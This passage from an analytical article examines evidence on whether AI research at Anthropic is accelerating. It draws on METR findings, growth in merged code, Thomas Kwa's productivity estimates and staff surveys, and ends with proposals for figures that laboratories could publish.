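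Ramez Naam wrote in September that no runaway acceleration was visible. METR's finding now provides good evidence that one leading company has sped up. Some of that evidence comes from unreleased models, so people using only public data could understandably have missed the speedup. But METR's two slopes can't establish that growth is continuing to accelerate, which is what "runaway" means. A doubled pace is also consistent with Naam's calculation that the feedback loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, because growing staff and computing can combine with a weak loop to double the pace.

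### Code output and staff surveys

Companies can measure their staff's output much sooner than they can measure a finished model. Compared with 2021 to 2024, Anthropic's contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code per day in late 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times as much in the second quarter. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose views not all his colleagues share, asks what this increase implies about research.

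He starts by assuming that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises with the square root of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code and other work are fairly poor substitutes or fairly good ones. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The share of time spent coding is a guess. If it were only a quarter, the same formula would give 1.7.

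Kwa considers three plausible ways in which the figure could overstate research:

- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment, programmers' finished work contained roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for that would reduce the gain in research to about 2.
- Researchers may produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for viewing a project's list of tasks.
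- They may spend more time coding than is useful because AI has made it more fun.

Longer code probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since AI was already writing most of the code when the increase was 2.5-fold. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. On Greenblatt's formula, even 2.8 times the research labour would speed up overall progress only about 1.8 times, because progress also depends on computing power.

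Staff surveys give larger numbers but are harder to trust. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated a median gain of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.6. Their later estimates for Mythos averaged 4 times, and in October, informal polls on the messaging service Slack averaged about 12 times for the company's best internal model. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji and judged their own work rather than the company's progress.

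People can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. Controlled studies may instead underestimate the speedup. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites one from METR that found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

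The survey answers rose from 2 to 4 to 12 within a year, which would look like intensification if taken at face value. But people who work faster may still have to wait for a training run, or may run experiments that lead nowhere. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. That is a real gain, though the extra experiments probably test ideas they had ranked lower. Another researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause of the speed-up.

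### What laboratories could publish

Outside researchers have asked AI companies to publish figures that would help settle these arguments. Ord proposes publishing generation times, which would show whether progress is faster because generations have become shorter or because each one achieves more. If generations had already stopped getting shorter, further acceleration would have to come from larger gains per generation.

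Breaking down research spending into staff, training, experiments and running AI systems that do research would help to establish whether acceleration is self-sustaining. If progress doubled while spending on experiments tripled, the feedback from AI could be much weaker than the doubling suggests. The same figures would show how much weight AI labour has in research, which is the main point on which Naam's estimate of the feedback loop differs from more optimistic ones.

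Growth in algorithmic efficiency would show how much improvement companies get from their research effort, but published estimates of that growth vary widely. Depending on the estimate used, the threshold for self-sustaining progress can be far above current estimates of how much AI helps with research, or below them. Companies would need to measure efficiency at a fixed training scale as well as at their largest to show how much of the growth depends on ever larger training runs.

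The share of advances made by AI would show how close a laboratory is to running without human researchers, and would test METR's 80% figure, but it would need a careful definition. If a person has an idea, an AI writes the code and runs forty experiments, and a person picks the version that goes into the next model, one company might credit the advance to AI and another to its staff. Companies could avoid some of this inconsistency by reporting whether people or AI did each stage, from choosing the problem to judging the result.
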